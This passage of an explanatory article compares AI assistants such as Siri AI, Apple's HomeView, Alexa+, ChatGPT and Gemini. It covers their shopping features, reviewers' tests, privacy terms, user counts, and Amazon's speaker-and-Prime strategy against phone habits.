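Apple mostly advertises Siri AI for actions inside a person's own apps, such as drafting an email, sharing edited photos or saving a recipe in Notes. Siri AI can also help split a bill through Apple Cash. HomeView is more limited because it runs only Apple's apps and selected video and audio apps from other companies, according to *Apple Unveils HomeView* (Voorhees, 2026).

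Alexa+ depends more on agreements with outside businesses. It can order a takeaway or a taxi without the customer touching a phone, provided the business is a partner and the customer has already linked an account. It can also buy from Amazon's store, which Amazon has tried to close to some competing AI agents. People who do most of their shopping there have a reason to use Alexa+ regardless of how well it converses.

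iClarified reported in November that OpenAI had introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an agent make purchases that the customer approves with Face ID, the iPhone's face recognition. Amazon also requires customers to use their phones to approve Amazon Wallet for a new company, so neither kind of purchase is fully hands-free.

These lists of partners and features establish what each assistant can attempt, not how often it succeeds.

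### What reviewers have tested

Most reviews cover one assistant at a time, and the reviewers had different homes, devices and expectations. Grush's review is a useful before-and-after comparison of Assistant and Gemini in a single home, but it doesn't include Alexa+.

Reviewers' opinions of Siri AI vary with what they wanted from it. Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*, was enthusiastic after a month with the test version. Smith (2026), in *iOS 27 preview*, called it "practical but plain". Christoffel wrote for 9to5Mac, whose readers follow Apple closely and had waited two years for a better Siri, so the praise doesn't show that Siri AI is better than ChatGPT. Both reviewers tried it before its release and before HomeView existed.

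Reviewers have had less time with HomeView. In *I tested the Apple HomeView for a week*, the Tom's Guide reviewer had been "expecting a lot more". Wilmot (2026) tested HomeView against the Echo Show 8 in *Is Apple's HomeView better than the Amazon Echo Show 8?* and considered the Echo its closest competitor. The comparison appeared on 19 November, six days after HomeView went on sale. That is long enough to judge a screen or a speaker, but not to find faults like the one with Tuohy's bathroom fan, which showed up only because she used the same command repeatedly.

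The Consumer Reports tester found Alexa+ comparable to other chatbots on general knowledge, with the same risk of errors. That impression predates the February release, and companies have since changed the models behind several of these products. Published benchmark scores for Claude or Gemini can't replace a newer comparison, because Amazon doesn't disclose which version of Claude answers a given question and Apple modifies the Gemini models it uses. Even with an excellent model, an assistant can also send a request to the wrong expert.

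A proper test would give each assistant the same requests, in the same home and in the same week, with someone checking the results. If one assistant succeeds 95% of the time and another 90%, a tester would need to give each about 430 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few reviewers would run a test that long, but a family would notice the difference, because at 20 requests a day it means one extra failure daily on average.

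### Privacy terms

Apple makes the strongest privacy promise. Siri AI handles some requests on the device and sends others to Private Cloud Compute, servers designed so that Apple neither stores personal data nor has access to it. Outside experts can inspect the system. Amazon keeps Alexa recordings and transcripts indefinitely unless the customer chooses otherwise. AppleInsider's staff generally liked Alexa+ but not its privacy policies.

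Apple's promise covers only what happens while the servers process a request. The Siri app still keeps a history of conversations and copies it between a person's devices through iCloud, Apple's online storage. People who switch to ChatGPT in the app are also using another company's service.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs partly on Google Cloud hardware, with a tamper-evident public record of every machine in use, according to an account quoted in *Apple Intelligence in appleOS 27* (2026). Apple's protection therefore depends on technical checks rather than on owning all the computers. Those checks are better than a bare promise, but few customers could verify the protection themselves.

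At the start of 2026, OpenAI and Google by default used consumers' chats in the ChatGPT and Gemini apps to improve their models, but let people turn this off. A smart speaker raises further problems that typing on a phone doesn't, such as activating by mistake and picking up the voices of guests who never agreed to its terms.

HomeView sensibly shows messages and calendar entries only when it recognises the person and that person's iPhone or iPad is nearby and recently unlocked. A visitor can ask about the weather but can't read the owner's texts. Households may care more about this privacy from others in the room than about the privacy from Apple that Private Cloud Compute provides.

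### Hundreds of millions against tens of millions

OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. On the day Amazon released Alexa+, Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported that the Gemini app had more than 750 million monthly users. Amazon claimed tens of millions of users for Alexa+, so ChatGPT had between 9 and 40 times as many.

The comparison is rough. ChatGPT and the Gemini app were available in most of the world, while Alexa+ was available only in North America. Amazon also didn't say what period its number covered. The Gemini figure covers the app, so it doesn't show how many people had Gemini on a speaker.

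Market share is just as hard to determine, because it depends on which market is measured. Alexa+ is a small newcomer among chatbots used for tasks such as essay writing, while ChatGPT has barely entered the market for speakers that control lights and other home devices. EMARKETER's forecast of about 78 million US Alexa users includes people who use the original Alexa, so it can't be compared with the number of ChatGPT users.

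### Speakers and Prime against phones and habit

One view is that Amazon has the advantage because its speakers are already in people's homes and Alexa+ costs Prime members nothing extra. Speaker owners don't have to download an app or get used to talking to a speaker. Another view is that Amazon came too late, because people who wanted a chatbot had already chosen one by February 2026 and had it on their phones.

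Events since then support the first view on hardware. Amazon reached tens of millions of customers largely through software updates, and few had gone back to the original Alexa by the time of the release. Apple had to design new devices and persuade people to buy them. Paolo Pescatore, an analyst at PP Foresight, told Reuters that "AI alone will not be enough" to make households do that. OpenAI, which has the most popular chatbot, is also planning a speaker, so it evidently thinks a phone isn't the best place for every conversation.

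But Google also has speakers in homes, and it can upgrade even the oldest. Every one of those households will have to decide what to do by Google's 2027 deadline, and some may leave. In a poll under Grush's article, eight of 29 voters (28%) were planning to move to another platform and six (21%) were switching to Gemini. With so few votes, the poll is hardly evidence that large numbers of users will move to Alexa.

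Including Alexa+ with Prime is less of an advantage than it looks, because Siri AI comes with the iPhone and the basic versions of Gemini for Home and ChatGPT are free. The bundle would matter most if Prime members were cancelling paid chatbot subscriptions, but Amazon has published no evidence that they are.

There is also good evidence for the argument from habit. Apple's Siri app offers a way to reach ChatGPT, even though Apple could have kept people inside its own assistant. Amazon built a website and a new phone app for Alexa+, which it would hardly have needed if people were content to do everything through a speaker. Even with a chatbot available on Fire TV, some of the most popular requests are still for the weather, sports scores and timers.

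Both views may be right about different requests. Someone cooking dinner will ask the nearest speaker to set a timer, but may plan a holiday with ChatGPT because last year's plans are there. Amazon needs people to bring Alexa+ the second kind of request if it is to be more than a better way to give simple commands. Following the same households for several months after they get Alexa+ would provide useful evidence of whether they open their other chatbots less often.
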